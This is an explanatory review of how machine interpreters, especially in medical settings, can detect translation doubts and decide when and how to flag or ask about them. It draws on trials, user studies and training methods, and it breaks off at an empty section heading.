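Liu and colleagues trained a program to judge whether a question had been inappropriate, based on the type of question and the reply. It was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for always guessing "inappropriate" and 73.7 percent for using the type of question alone. A translator could use such a program to notice its mistake and ask the speaker to rephrase. But the program worked from transcripts of the replies, and a recogniser in a noisy room would probably produce less accurate ones. The program also struggled when people ignored a bad question,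 because their replies looked like answers to a good one. Ignoring the question works well with a human listener, but a recogniser that has just failed on "hyperbaric" may well fail on it again.

These speakers were reading sentences in a laboratory and had no reason to worry about their answers. A patient might try hard to answer a senseless question from a hospital's speech translator, which would then insert her answer into her sentence.

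### Free conversation with and without questions

BBN's 2012 test and SRI's 2013 test both left out much of what happens in a real conversation. Every utterance contained a planted problem, so the tests could not measure how often the systems would interrupt someone who had said something easy to translate. The systems questioned only the English speaker, so in a clinic they could have questioned the doctor but not Raul's mother. NIST allowed systems up to three attempts at clarification in its first evaluation and told the English speakers to be cooperative. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that two people can often repair some errors themselves, and that a thorough test would compare those repairs with the machine's.

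A trial in January 2015 filled most of these gaps. NIST's *BOLT Phase 3 Activity C Evaluation Plan* (2015) called for people to hold mostly unscripted conversations, with the machine's questions switched on in some and off in others. The only planted problems were unfamiliar names, used in some of the scenarios. *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues, 2015) reports the results for BBN's latest system, which could question either speaker.

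Nine pairs, each with one English speaker and one Arabic speaker, sat in rooms separated by a glass wall and communicated only through the system. One person in each conversation had eight minutes to achieve a goal, such as finding out how much damage a natural disaster had done. Each pair had one two-hour session with the system asking questions and one without. Six judges rated each conversation from −3 to +3.

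| Measure | Questions on | Questions off |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held | 113 | 125 |
| Average length | 396 seconds | 378 seconds |
| English speaker's turns per conversation | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Arabic speaker's turns per conversation | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Goal achieved | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Translation quality | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Goal achieved, difficult scenarios | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Goal achieved, easy scenarios | 2.47 | 2.73 |

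When the translator could ask questions, conversations took longer and people were slightly less likely to achieve their goals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that questions help only when the system is struggling, because scores rose in the difficult scenarios. This evidence is weak because they defined a difficult scenario as one that had scored below average without questions, and scenarios chosen for low scores tend to score higher the next time even if nothing changes. The same effect could also explain why scores fell in the easy scenarios. The rise in the difficult scenarios was also only a tenth of a point.

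One reason for the disappointing result is that there were fewer errors to fix. BBN's recogniser got 23 percent of words wrong on the difficult utterances of 2012, but only 5.7 percent in English and 6.8 percent in Arabic in these conversations. People also did well without any help, scoring an average of 2.40 out of 3. They could rephrase and check things for themselves.

The detector was another weakness. It found 30 percent of the misrecognised English words and 24 percent of the Arabic ones. BBN had set it to flag about 1 percent of correctly recognised words in English and 2 percent in Arabic. If those rates held during the trial, roughly a third of the English words it flagged, and more than half of the Arabic ones, had been recognised correctly. In one case the system asked whether a drawn-out "yeah" was a name. It asked 420 questions, about one every 1.8 minutes, nearly as often as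 friends and relatives ask each other to clarify.

Despite this, the judges tended to agree that the questions had helped, with an average rating of 1.70. A question can look helpful even when the conversation as a whole goes no better, so a hospital should be careful about relying on people's opinions of individual questions.

The trial is the strongest evidence against frequent questions, but it tested only a narrow kind of question. The 2015 system looked for speech recognition errors and asked whether the doubtful stretch was a name. The speaker could say yes, rephrase or tell it to go ahead. It could not ask about meaning, such as whether Raul's mother meant dizzy or nauseous. NIST also chose educated speakers without heavy regional accents. The overall score for achieving a goal might hardly change if one dose was wrong.

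Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people switch the questions on when a conversation becomes difficult. They note that this assumes people can tell when the system is having trouble. With Converser, a hospital translator, users did even more of the work. According to MultiLingual's *Automatic interpretation for health care*, they could check and correct the recognised text before the system translated it, and the hospital group Kaiser Permanente piloted Converser in San Francisco in 2011. *Adjusting Interaction Levels in a Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2015) describes a revision after the pilot that made the amount of checking adjustable.

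### What products do now

Most current products leave it to the speakers to fix misunderstandings. Boostlingo's *Working With AI Interpreting*, a guide from a company that sells both human and machine interpreting, states that current AI systems do not flag confusion or ask for clarification unprompted. It adds that more sophisticated tools are beginning to check that they have important numbers or terms right, but it does not name the tools or say how well this works. The company has an interest in presenting its human interpreters as necessary, but its description of current systems fits OpenAI's and Google's live translators.

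Boostlingo advises users to take short turns, restate anything that gets an odd reply, and ask the other person to repeat important information back. Listening for odd replies would not have helped the Kansas trooper, who got a plausible "yes". Repeating information back is more promising. If a machine turned a doctor's "fifteen" into "fifty", the patient would repeat "fifty" and the doctor would probably notice the mistake, even if the machine had not detected it. This would fail if the machine turned "fifty" back into "fifteen" when translating the patient's reply.

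Some companies offer a human interpreter as a backup. *Human Escalation* (Heldenberg, 2026) describes how clinicians using No Barrier, a medical interpreting product, can switch to a professional interpreter during a visit. Heldenberg co-founded the company that makes it. The clinician has to notice the need for an interpreter, however, and people in the Toronto test missed many errors. No Barrier's guide, *AI vs Human Medical Interpreters*, lists recognising when clarification is needed among the strengths of human interpreters. LingualAI, the Houston app, is meant to bring in a human automatically, but its trial did not test that feature.

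The medical software company Sully.ai instead promises, on its page *What is the AI Interpreter*, that its product preserves drug names and key clinical terms and that every translation remains a draft until a human approves it. Approval is a reasonable safeguard for written instructions if the person approving them can read both languages. But a doctor who speaks no Spanish cannot judge a draft translation of what Raul's mother said, and in a live conversation would have to act on it almost immediately.

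These are all companies' descriptions of their own products. No independent study appears to have measured whether a current product's confirmations or handovers prevent errors, or how often they interrupt people needlessly. The Melbourne hospital trial could provide better evidence because it covers consultations and inpatient care. But Lagonsin reports that Monash Health is both evaluating the tool and developing it with its maker, Heidi, so an outside team would still need to check the results.

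## At what moment, and in what form, should the doubt be signalled?

BBN's translator asked its questions before translating. A system could instead ask mid-sentence, or translate first and check afterwards. In simultaneous mode, it can also wait to hear more before it speaks.

### Waiting for more speech

A simultaneous translator repeatedly chooses between taking in more speech, which engineers call reading, and committing to some words of the translation, which they call writing. If it writes early, the listener gets the translation sooner, but the rest of the sentence may prove it wrong. For example, when someone says in English, "He walked to the bank of the river", a translator into German that writes right after "bank" may well choose *Bank*, which can mean a financial institution or a bench but not the side of a river. If it waits for "of the river", it will choose *Ufer*. The extra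 second settles the doubt without anyone having to answer a question.

The simplest systems wait for a fixed time before they start, which delays easy sentences as much as hard ones. Hoang and Axelrod (2026), in *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation*, an October paper, trained a model to decide for itself. The training examples came from the model's own translations:

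1. The model translates a complete recording, then only its first two seconds, its first four seconds and so on.
2. A program compares each partial translation with the complete one and keeps the opening words that match. In the sentence about the river, *Er ging* ("he walked") would match, but *zur Bank* would not.
3. The model learns to produce the matching words at that point and then wait.

In use, the model makes a decision after every two seconds of speech. It takes the probability of the likeliest next word, subtracts the probability of stopping, and writes the word only if the difference reaches a threshold, τ:

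*p*(next word) − *p*(stop) ≥ τ

If the next word has a probability of 0.55 and stopping has 0.30, the difference is 0.25. The model would write the word if the threshold τ were 0 and wait if τ were 0.5. A higher threshold makes the model slower and more cautious.

Training cut the calibration error of these decisions by 63 to 68 percent overall, and by 68 to 80 percent early in an utterance, when the model has received the least speech. These results came from a version that kept the speech and its own output in one continuous record, including the points where it had waited. In a version that rebuilt its input after every block, training cut the error by only 3 to 11 percent overall and made it slightly worse early on. Hoang and Axelrod also averaged translation quality over a range of permitted delays. The trained model scored 66.4 into German with the confidence rule and 57.2 with a fixed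 initial wait. The corresponding scores into Chinese were 45.0 and 41.3. The recordings were of people reading aloud, so hesitant conversation may be harder.

The confidence in this rule measures whether more speech would change the translation, not whether the translation is right. If the model translates *mareado* as "dizzy" after two seconds and again after the whole sentence, the training treats "dizzy" as safe because the two versions match. Waiting would help if Raul's mother went on to say that everything was spinning around him, but if she moved on to the family's diabetes, the system would have to ask about the word or flag it.

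*Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator between English and Chinese that decides more often, either adding words or waiting after every 320 milliseconds of speech. In its training data, a word counts as ready once its probability reaches about 37 percent of what it would be with the whole recording. The translator trails the speaker by an average of 1.74 seconds into Chinese and 2.08 seconds into English, not counting computing time. Neither system revises what it has written, so an early mistake stays. Some captioning systems replace earlier words, which makes the text flicker, but a system that speaks can only correct itself aloud.

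Designers have good reasons to keep the delay short. In *SimulPL*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used research on interpreting to list what audiences want from a simultaneous translation: accuracy, the speaker's word order, the key points, simple sentences and no unnecessary delay. They then trained models to satisfy those preferences. The list does not include warnings about doubtful words, so this training does not reward a model for showing uncertainty.

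In *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (January 2026), Zhang, Yang and Nakamura gave a language model four actions that human interpreters use: cutting a long sentence in two, dropping fillers and repetitions, summarising overlapping phrases, and replacing a repeated noun with a pronoun. On conference talks translated from English into Chinese, a version that could cut sentences and drop fillers and repetitions scored 62.8 on a standard quality measure with a delay of 2.1 seconds, compared with 57.2 and 2.5 seconds for a method that only split sentences into short segments. Quality rose slightly for translation into German, and the delay hardly changed.

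These tests used written transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' sample instructions also give the model each complete sentence and tell it to simulate working through it word by word, so the delays may be longer in live use. None of the four actions flags a doubt or asks about it. Dropping repetitions could also lose meaning, such as the worry the mother showed by repeating *mareado, mareado, mareado*.

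### Three moments for a question

Asking a question mid-sentence gets the earliest answer, but it interrupts someone who may be about to settle the doubt, and Raul's mother might never get back to the diabetes. Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners in ordinary conversation usually let the speaker finish. Breaking in makes sense when waiting would make matters worse. If a trolley is drowning out every word, the mother will have to repeat everything she says until it has passed, so the system should stop her at once. The system would also have to be capable of breaking in. *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of voice models, defines this as starting at least a second before the user stops talking.

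Signalling doubt at the end of the speaker's turn is a better default than interrupting her. By then the system has all the evidence the turn will provide, and the speaker doesn't lose her thread. But a long turn may raise several doubts, and she may not remember exactly how she put the first one. In consecutive mode, the doctor also hears no translation until the speaker has answered the system's questions.

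The system can avoid that silence by giving a provisional rendering first. The doctor hears, "He was dizzy. The interpreter is checking that word," while the system asks the mother. If she says Raul felt sick, the doctor hears, "Correction from the interpreter: nauseous, not dizzy." The correction should name the word it replaces, or the doctor may write down both symptoms.

Whether a provisional rendering is safe depends on how soon the listener will act on it. Suppose the system is unsure whether the mother said that Raul's grandfather developed diabetes in 2005 or 2015. The doctor will not use the year until writing up the family history, so a correction a minute later does no harm. Suppose instead that a nurse holding a syringe asks whether Raul has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The mother's answer is partly lost in noise, and the system says "No" while it checks. The nurse may give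 the injection before a correction arrives. In that case the system should hold back the answer and say at once that it is checking.

A system that works from sound alone can't see a syringe, so it would have to judge urgency from what is being discussed. A hospital could set it to hold back doubtful answers about allergies, doses and consent, and to give provisional translations of most others. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) gives some support for using different rules in different situations. In its experiment, AI agents learned when to cut off another agent that was speaking. They did best on the task they had trained for, though the training also helped on other tasks. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how a patient would react to being cut off.

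### Questions, hedges and tone of voice

A spoken question takes time, but it makes the doubt obvious and gives someone the chance to resolve it. A spoken hedge, such as "He was probably dizzy," adds almost no time but leaves the doubt unresolved, and the doctor may think "probably" was part of what the mother said.

Research on court interpreting suggests that listeners readily make this mistake. Berk-Seligson's mock jurors judged a witness partly by the interpreter's wording. *Interpreting accent in the courtroom* found that participants rated a witness as more credible, honest and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent. Earlier research had found the opposite, so the direction of the accent effect is uncertain.

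A hedge would more often count against the speaker. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written AI explanations, earlier research shows that hedged wording lowers people's trust and confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong. A doctor who thinks the hedge came from Raul's mother may see her as an unreliable witness to her son's illness, and if the translation was right, she loses that trust for no reason.

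*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes numbers and words such as "probably" as ordinary ways for people to express doubt. Numbers are more precise, but "There is a 60 percent chance that he was dizzy" sounds like a medical estimate. A doctor would have to work out that the figure refers to the interpreter's doubt about a Spanish word.

A designer could also make the synthetic voice hesitate. As with a verbal hedge, the doctor may think the mother is hesitating, and a change in tone is easier to miss. It would be more useful to give the system one voice for the mother's words and another for its own remarks, much as court interpreters call themselves "the interpreter" when they speak for themselves.

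The last spoken option is to give the listener both meanings. "The word she used can mean dizzy or nauseous" makes clear that the ambiguity is in the Spanish word, whereas "He was dizzy, or possibly nauseous" could make the mother sound unsure. The doctor can then decide whether the difference matters and, if it does, ask "Was the room spinning?", which the system interprets like any other question. This keeps the doctor in charge of the consultation and avoids a separate exchange in Spanish.

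Offering two meanings works less well when the doubt is about which word was said. If the doctor is told that the mother said either "dizzy" or "yellow", she has to resolve something the mother could settle by repeating one word. It also fails if neither meaning is right, since the doctor can't check the Spanish. Courts would probably not allow it, because Washington's court interpreters must not explain a word or give two versions of it.

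### Who is told, and in which language

Like a hospital interpreter, the machine should tell the doctor in English that it is about to ask Raul's mother a question in Spanish. Otherwise the doctor can't tell whether it is checking a word, giving advice or answering the mother's question itself, as the interpreters in Davidson's clinic often did.

The mother needs the same warning when the doubt is about the doctor's words. If the machine asks the doctor about a dose in English, she may think they are discussing something too serious to tell her. The machine should tell her in Spanish that it is checking what the doctor said.

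These announcements can be short, and a machine can make one of them silently by showing "Checking one word with the patient's mother" on the doctor's screen while it asks the mother its question aloud. After she answers, the doctor should get the question as well as the answer, because "his head was spinning" means less if the doctor doesn't know that the mother was choosing between two options. A patient who can't read, or who is lying down with her eyes closed, would need a spoken announcement.

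If the system silently marks its doubt for the doctor alone, for example by showing "nauseous?" beside the mother's words on a screen she can't see or read, the mother won't know there is a question that only she can answer. She corrected the doctor's "yellow" in Boston because she heard it. The system should either ask her or give the doctor an easy way to do so, such as a button that puts the question to her in Spanish.

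No trial seems to have compared announced questions with private ones. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (Kang, Hwang and Lee, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied a chat program that rephrased teenagers' slang for older relatives and older relatives' language for teenagers. Sixteen pairs of Korean family members tried three versions of the program. One left messages unchanged, one replaced each message with a rephrased one, and one showed both together.

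Participants rated the quality of their conversations at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw both versions, 3.00 with no help and 2.62 when they saw only the program's version. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but ratings were clearly lower with only the program's version than with both. People who saw only the program's version couldn't tell whether an odd phrase was a bad rendering or what their relative had meant. Some said mismatched replies left them frustrated and disconnected.

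This was typed chat within one language, and both people could read the original. A doctor who reads no Spanish would gain less from seeing the mother's words. But a hedge creates the same confusion over whose words were odd, and in the chat that confusion arose between people who knew each other well.

### What people do with marks on a screen

A flag on a screen works only if someone looks at it. *Souffleur* (2026) describes a phone display for people to glance at during spoken conversations. In a small pilot, nobody tapped the display while talking, so nobody saw the fuller wording that was one tap away. The participants had not been trained to use it, but a doctor with a patient in front of them is unlikely to tap more often. A flag should therefore show the alternative meaning immediately instead of hiding it behind an icon.

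The mark must also be shown to someone who can use it. Sible and Chiang's phone translator does this by highlighting words in the user's own language. They did not test how people responded to the highlights, but other researchers have tested similar aids.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. For each sentence, they decided whether they would give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty saw a label from a quality estimator, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning." The other 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English.

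The main score rewarded confident right decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. The quality labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. For dangerous errors, however, the result was reversed. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision about some of the mistranslated sentences.

| What the sentence said | Risk from the mistranslation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
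|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

One reason is that the estimator was sometimes wrong. Of the nine translations that bilingual physicians rated as at least a moderate risk, it labelled two as consistent with the original. Back-translation let physicians see what had gone wrong. It may also have made them more suspicious of translations overall, since it adds its own mistakes and the group using it did worse on the good translations. Physicians still had more confidence in the quality labels, which they rated 2.6 out of 5 for clinical use, compared with 1.6 for the translation system whose back-translations the other group saw.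 A hospital that chose a flag by doctors' preference could therefore choose the one that misses more dangerous errors.

A newer study tested a wider range of aids on people with no medical training. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers 20 pieces of advice about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which needed correction. Participants spoke little or no Spanish. They decided whether each translation was safe to give to a neighbour, then decided again with one of four aids:

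| Aid | Right decisions | Mental burden (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful Spanish words highlighted | 64.7% | 4.94 |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 4.06 |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 4.00 |

The table of questions and answers checks individual facts. For example, a program might generate the question "How long should you stay at home?" and answer it once from the English and once from the back-translation. If the answers are "ten days" and "two days", the reader can see the problem without knowing Spanish. Highlighting was the only aid that did not significantly improve people's decisions, probably because the highlights were on words they could not read. The written assessments led people to switch from a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.8 percent for the table.

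A doctor in mid-conversation doesn't have the time that Ki and colleagues' participants had to read and compare. Reading a back-translation of every sentence would slow a consultation badly, but a live system could use this check for a few important facts. Before speaking a doctor's instructions in Spanish, it could show "Dose: 15 mg" and "Twice a day", taken from the Spanish translation, and the doctor could stop it if either was wrong.

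### When people follow every flag

Highlights might work better in a language that the user can read, as the doctor can when the mother's words are translated into English. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 people who knew English well and French to varying degrees. Participants listened to 16 French passages and read a machine's English translation of each sentence. They could send any sentence to a "professional" for a correct version. A program then tried to answer a question about the passage using the resulting English text.

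A right answer earned up to 12 points and a wrong one lost 6. Each request reduced the reward for a right answer, from 12 points to 9 if the participant asked about one sentence in a passage of four. By the reasoning behind the threshold for interrupting, asking was worthwhile if the sentence had more than about a 17 percent chance of containing an error that would make the answer wrong. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw a French transcript and a third saw suspected errors highlighted in the English.

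| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average points, everyone | Average points, people with basic French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 34.0 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 | 41.8 |

People with highlights got the most answers right but earned the fewest points, because they often requested a new version of any sentence containing a highlight. A doctor who did the same in a clinic would stop to query every highlight. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are the better aid. For a doctor who speaks no Spanish, the last column matters more, and there the transcript did worst and the highlights did slightly better than no help. Each figure in that column comes from only four or five people, so it is weak evidence. A live system's highlights would also be worse than these, because the program that made them had a correct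 English version of the speech.

These results suggest that false alarms do more harm than a designer might expect from a silent mark. A wrong highlight is harmless if the doctor ignores it, but Han and colleagues' participants tended not to. After too many false marks, doctors might instead learn to ignore them all. Neither study could show whether that happens over weeks of use, because Han and colleagues' sessions lasted at most about 40 minutes and Ki and colleagues' about 15.

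A system could save its uncertainty marks for fluent sentences, where people are more likely to miss an error. The 2025 survey *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* reports that clumsy wording lowers people's trust more than a wrong meaning does, though a wrong meaning can mislead them more. Participants in Han and colleagues' study also quickly learned to spot incomplete or unnatural sentences.

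## How could a machine learn when to interrupt?

A machine interpreter needs an interruption policy, a rule for deciding whether, when and how to flag a doubt or ask about it. Developers can write the policy by hand, train the system to copy human interpreters, or train it in simulated conversations by rewarding good results. Writing the policy by hand takes the least data and computing, so most developers would probably start there.

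### Written instructions

A system built on a language model can take instructions in ordinary English. In Fantinuoli's illustration, if the speech recogniser's confidence is below 0.75 or the estimated translation quality is below 0.6, the system should paraphrase cautiously and add a short hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. If it can't tell whether the speaker has finished, it should pause for up to 400 milliseconds before committing itself. He says developers would have to test the numbers in each setting. They would need recordings from that setting with the errors marked, but no training data.

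In the sample, the system never asks anyone anything, and its hedge changes the speaker's message. Suppose a doctor says "Take 15 milligrams" and the recogniser gives "15" a confidence of 0.7. A patient who hears "approximately 15 milligrams" may think that a little more or less is fine. Leaving the number out would be no better. The cut-offs also ignore the stakes, so a dose with a confidence of 0.8 would go through unmarked, as would *mareado* at 0.97.

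A developer could write a better instruction, such as to confirm every dose and ask about any symptom word with two meanings. A general instruction to ask more questions works less well. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a chat assistant, leaving some as vague as "Help me work on this article". Seven language models asked about fewer than 11 percent of the vague requests. Encouraging one of them to ask raised its rate of asking from 2.0 to 47.2 percent on the vaguest requests, but also from 1.6 to 42.8 percent on complete ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), a smaller model whose instructions let it choose between asking and answering did worse, asking about 41.0 percent of clear questions and only 32.9 percent of ambiguous ones.

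### Copying human interpreters

A system could instead learn from recordings of interpreters at work by predicting what the interpreter did at each point. This requires many hours of speech in both languages, with every request for clarification marked. Such recordings would be a good source of natural wording for questions but a poor guide to when to ask them.

A model trained to imitate interpreters may not learn to ask for clarification, because interpreters rarely do. Fantinuoli notes that they reformulate, simplify or omit, and ask only when necessary. Suppose an interpreter asks a question after 1 utterance in every 100. A model that never asks would match the interpreter 99 percent of the time, so training would do little to teach it the exception. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure even when they trained a model on about 1,300 conversations chosen to show clarification. The model's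 answers improved, but it never asked a question in testing.

Silence in a recording also doesn't show that the interpreter was sure. The interpreter may have made a mistake without noticing, or chosen a vaguer word to hide a doubt. Even an interpreter who was sure may have had a reason the microphone missed, such as seeing that Raul was pale and not yellow. A model trained on the sound alone would learn to stay silent in all these cases, including those where a question would have prevented an error.

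Experts could review the recordings and mark where a question would have helped. They would need to know what the speaker meant, and they might disagree about when to stop and ask, as the online workers in Stoyanchev and colleagues' study often did.

Copying can work very well when the examples are reliable. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game from conversations about shopping, in which a customer mentions "that jacket" and an assistant has to work out which one. A program that knew the answer found an efficient series of questions for each case. A model trained to copy this program asked in every ambiguous case and never in a clear one. The decision was easy, though, because the model received a list of the items the customer might mean, which an interpreter doesn't have for Raul's mother. When the list had only one item, the model didn't need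 to ask.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also point out that better examples would not fix one limit of training by imitation. It treats a needless question and a wrong answer as the same kind of mismatch, so the model behaves the same way whether a mistake would be trivial or dangerous.

### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning avoids this limit by letting a system try different actions and giving it a numerical reward for each result. In the shopping game, the assistant gained 1 point for the right item and lost 1 for a wrong item and 0.1 for each question it asked.

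A machine interpreter could practise with two simulated people, a mother who knows the facts and speaks Spanish and a doctor who hears only the English. Developers would give the mother a list of facts to convey and plant problems in her speech, such as a word with two meanings or a noise over a number. At the end, a program would quiz the doctor. The reward could be:

*R* = Σ *wᵢuᵢ* − *cn*

Here *wᵢ* is the importance of fact *i*. The value of *uᵢ* is 1 if the doctor has understood the fact, 0 if the doctor knows it is in doubt, and −1 if the doctor believes something false. The number of interruptions is *n*, and each carries a penalty of *c*.

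Suppose the mother has to convey that Raul felt nauseous (importance 10), that he had no fever (5) and that diabetes runs in his father's family (5). Each interruption carries a penalty of 1. One practice conversation might go like this:

1. The mother says in Spanish that Raul was *mareado*, that he had no fever, and that his father's relatives have diabetes.
2. The interpreter tells the doctor that it is checking a word, and asks her whether his head was spinning or he felt like vomiting.
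3. She says that he felt like vomiting.
4. The interpreter gives the doctor all three facts in English.
5. The program quizzes the doctor, who gets all three right. The reward is 10 + 5 + 5 − 1 = 19.

The table compares this with other choices and with conversations in which the mother means "dizzy". It assumes a mark on the doctor's screen carries no penalty.

| What the interpreter does | Reward if she means "nauseous" | Reward if she means "dizzy" |
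|---|---|---|
| Says "dizzy" without asking | 0 | 20 |
| Shows the doctor both meanings on a screen | 10 | 10 |
| Asks about *mareado* | 19 | 19 |
| Asks separately about all three facts | 17 | 17 |

If 3 mothers in 100 mean "nauseous", saying "dizzy" scores 19.4 on average and asking scores 19, so the system should learn to say "dizzy" without asking. If more than 5 in 100 do, it should learn to ask. It can find this threshold by trial and error, without anyone telling it the probability.

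However, the system will learn the proportions in the simulation, which may differ from those in the clinic. Developers might make half the mothers mean "nauseous" to give the system more practice with the rarer meaning. Saying "dizzy" would then earn only 10 on average, and the system would learn to question nearly every patient who used the ambiguous word. The simulation therefore needs realistic rates of error and ambiguity, which developers could estimate only from real consultations.

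It is also hard to tell which question earned the reward. A common training method runs the same scene several times and makes the choices in the better-than-average runs more likely. Suppose four runs earn 0, 17, 19 and 19, for an average of 13.75, and the run that earned 17 included three questions, two of them useless. Because that run beat the average, training encourages all three questions. It would discourage the extra questions only once silent guesses had become rare enough for the average to rise above 17.

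### Teaching language models to ask

Researchers have tried several ways to credit each question separately. They tested these methods in typed chats between one person and a machine, where the person who answers the question also receives the result and nobody else has to wait.

One approach judges a question by the later turns it leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated several users who typed the same words but meant different things. Each user answered the model's question, and the model then answered the original query. A question scored well if it led to the right answer for more of the users, and a direct answer won any tie. Training on these scores improved final answers by about 5 points out of 100, compared with training on ratings of single replies. It helped less with deciding when to ask.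 One model's choices matched people's judgements of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, while choosing at random, but asking equally often, matched 52.1 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues reward a model separately for what it asks and when it asks. They score each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. "Could you provide more context?" scores low if the user just repeats the query, while "Which period are you asking about?" scores higher if the reply settles the year. To teach the model when to ask, they add 0.3 to the reward if it asks about an ambiguous query and subtract 0.3 if it asks about a clear query or fails to ask about an ambiguous one.

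On queries about financial tables, a model trained with a reward for asking at the right time asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous queries and 26.0 percent of clear ones. Only 16 percent of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates about three in five of its clarifying questions would be needless. Without that reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1 percent of ambiguous queries.

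Zhang, Bao and colleagues reported far fewer needless questions. Before training, they mapped out possible conversations and scored each question by the facts it obtained immediately and by how well the conversation could go afterward. Their trained model responded with a question to 88 to 91 percent of vague requests and 5.2 percent of complete ones. On ambiguous factual questions from a different dataset, it asked for clarification only 16.3 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent before training. A policy that works well on one kind of conversation may therefore need more training before a hospital can use it.

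The best evidence from real users is more about what to ask than when to ask it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hid details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then had 76 people describe photographs to the model, which used their answers to produce a matching picture. People got closer matches than with the untrained model and answered fewer questions per picture (2.81 instead of 4.90). But the questions were about 21 words longer on average, and the answers about 17 words longer. The model kept asking until the person stopped it or it reached 15 questions, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned when to stop.

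Longer questions may suit someone at a keyboard, but a frightened mother has to follow them by ear while a doctor waits. For an interpreter, the penalty should therefore depend on both the number of questions and how long the whole exchange takes, including the announcement to the doctor.

In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's design, one model writes both a question and an answer, and a small added program learns which to use. This could be useful for interpreting because developers could leave the translation model unchanged and train only the program that chooses between translating and asking. In the shopping game, this program did about as well as copying the perfect examples, and almost all its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was possible. That rule suited a game in which every mistake had the same penalty, but it would produce far too many questions in a clinic.

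Developers could vary the rule with the stakes by giving the system the penalties as part of its input. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes training a model this way, so that it can ask more or less often as the penalties change. A hospital could then set a low penalty for questions about doses and a higher one for questions about small talk, without retraining the system.

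### Learning to take the floor

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so it has to learn when to do each. A chat model never has to interrupt, because it receives each message complete. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways researchers have built this ability. Moshi processes the user's speech and its own as parallel streams, SALM-Duplex learns when to listen and when to speak, and other designs add a separate controller to an existing speech model.

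Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, trained such a controller on 2,981 hours of mostly real conversation, recorded with each speaker on a separate channel. For every 40 milliseconds of sound, the controller chooses one of five labels, which act as commands to the speech model:

- **No action:** carry on speaking or stay silent.
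- **Normal turn:** start speaking after the other person has finished.
- **Interruptive turn:** start speaking before the other person has finished.
- **Backchannel:** say something brief, such as "uh huh", without taking over.
- **Barge-in:** stop, because the other person has broken in.

A two-minute recording contains 3,000 of these decisions, but on average only about eight normal turns, interruptions and backchannels. If each event were labelled at a single instant, the controller would have very few examples to learn from, and a slightly early response would count as an error. Pan and colleagues therefore extend each label backwards from the moment the person began to speak, since people decide to speak a little before they start. They also train the controller to follow instructions about style, which range from patient (never interrupting) to assertive (always interrupting).

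The labels are based mainly on when people speak rather than why. An excited friend who finishes someone's sentence gets the same interruptive label as a listener who urgently needs to correct a dose. The controller can therefore learn how people interrupt, but not whether doubt about a translation justifies interrupting.

An interpreter could combine the two kinds of training. A policy trained on outcomes would decide whether a word needs checking, and a controller like this one would choose a good moment to interrupt. The controller would need extra commands, such as "ask the speaker" and "warn the listener", and training on conversations with three voices in two languages. It would also have to tell whether a mother has finished speaking or only paused to find a word, when both the interpreter and the doctor might be about to speak.

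### Rewards that teach the wrong habit

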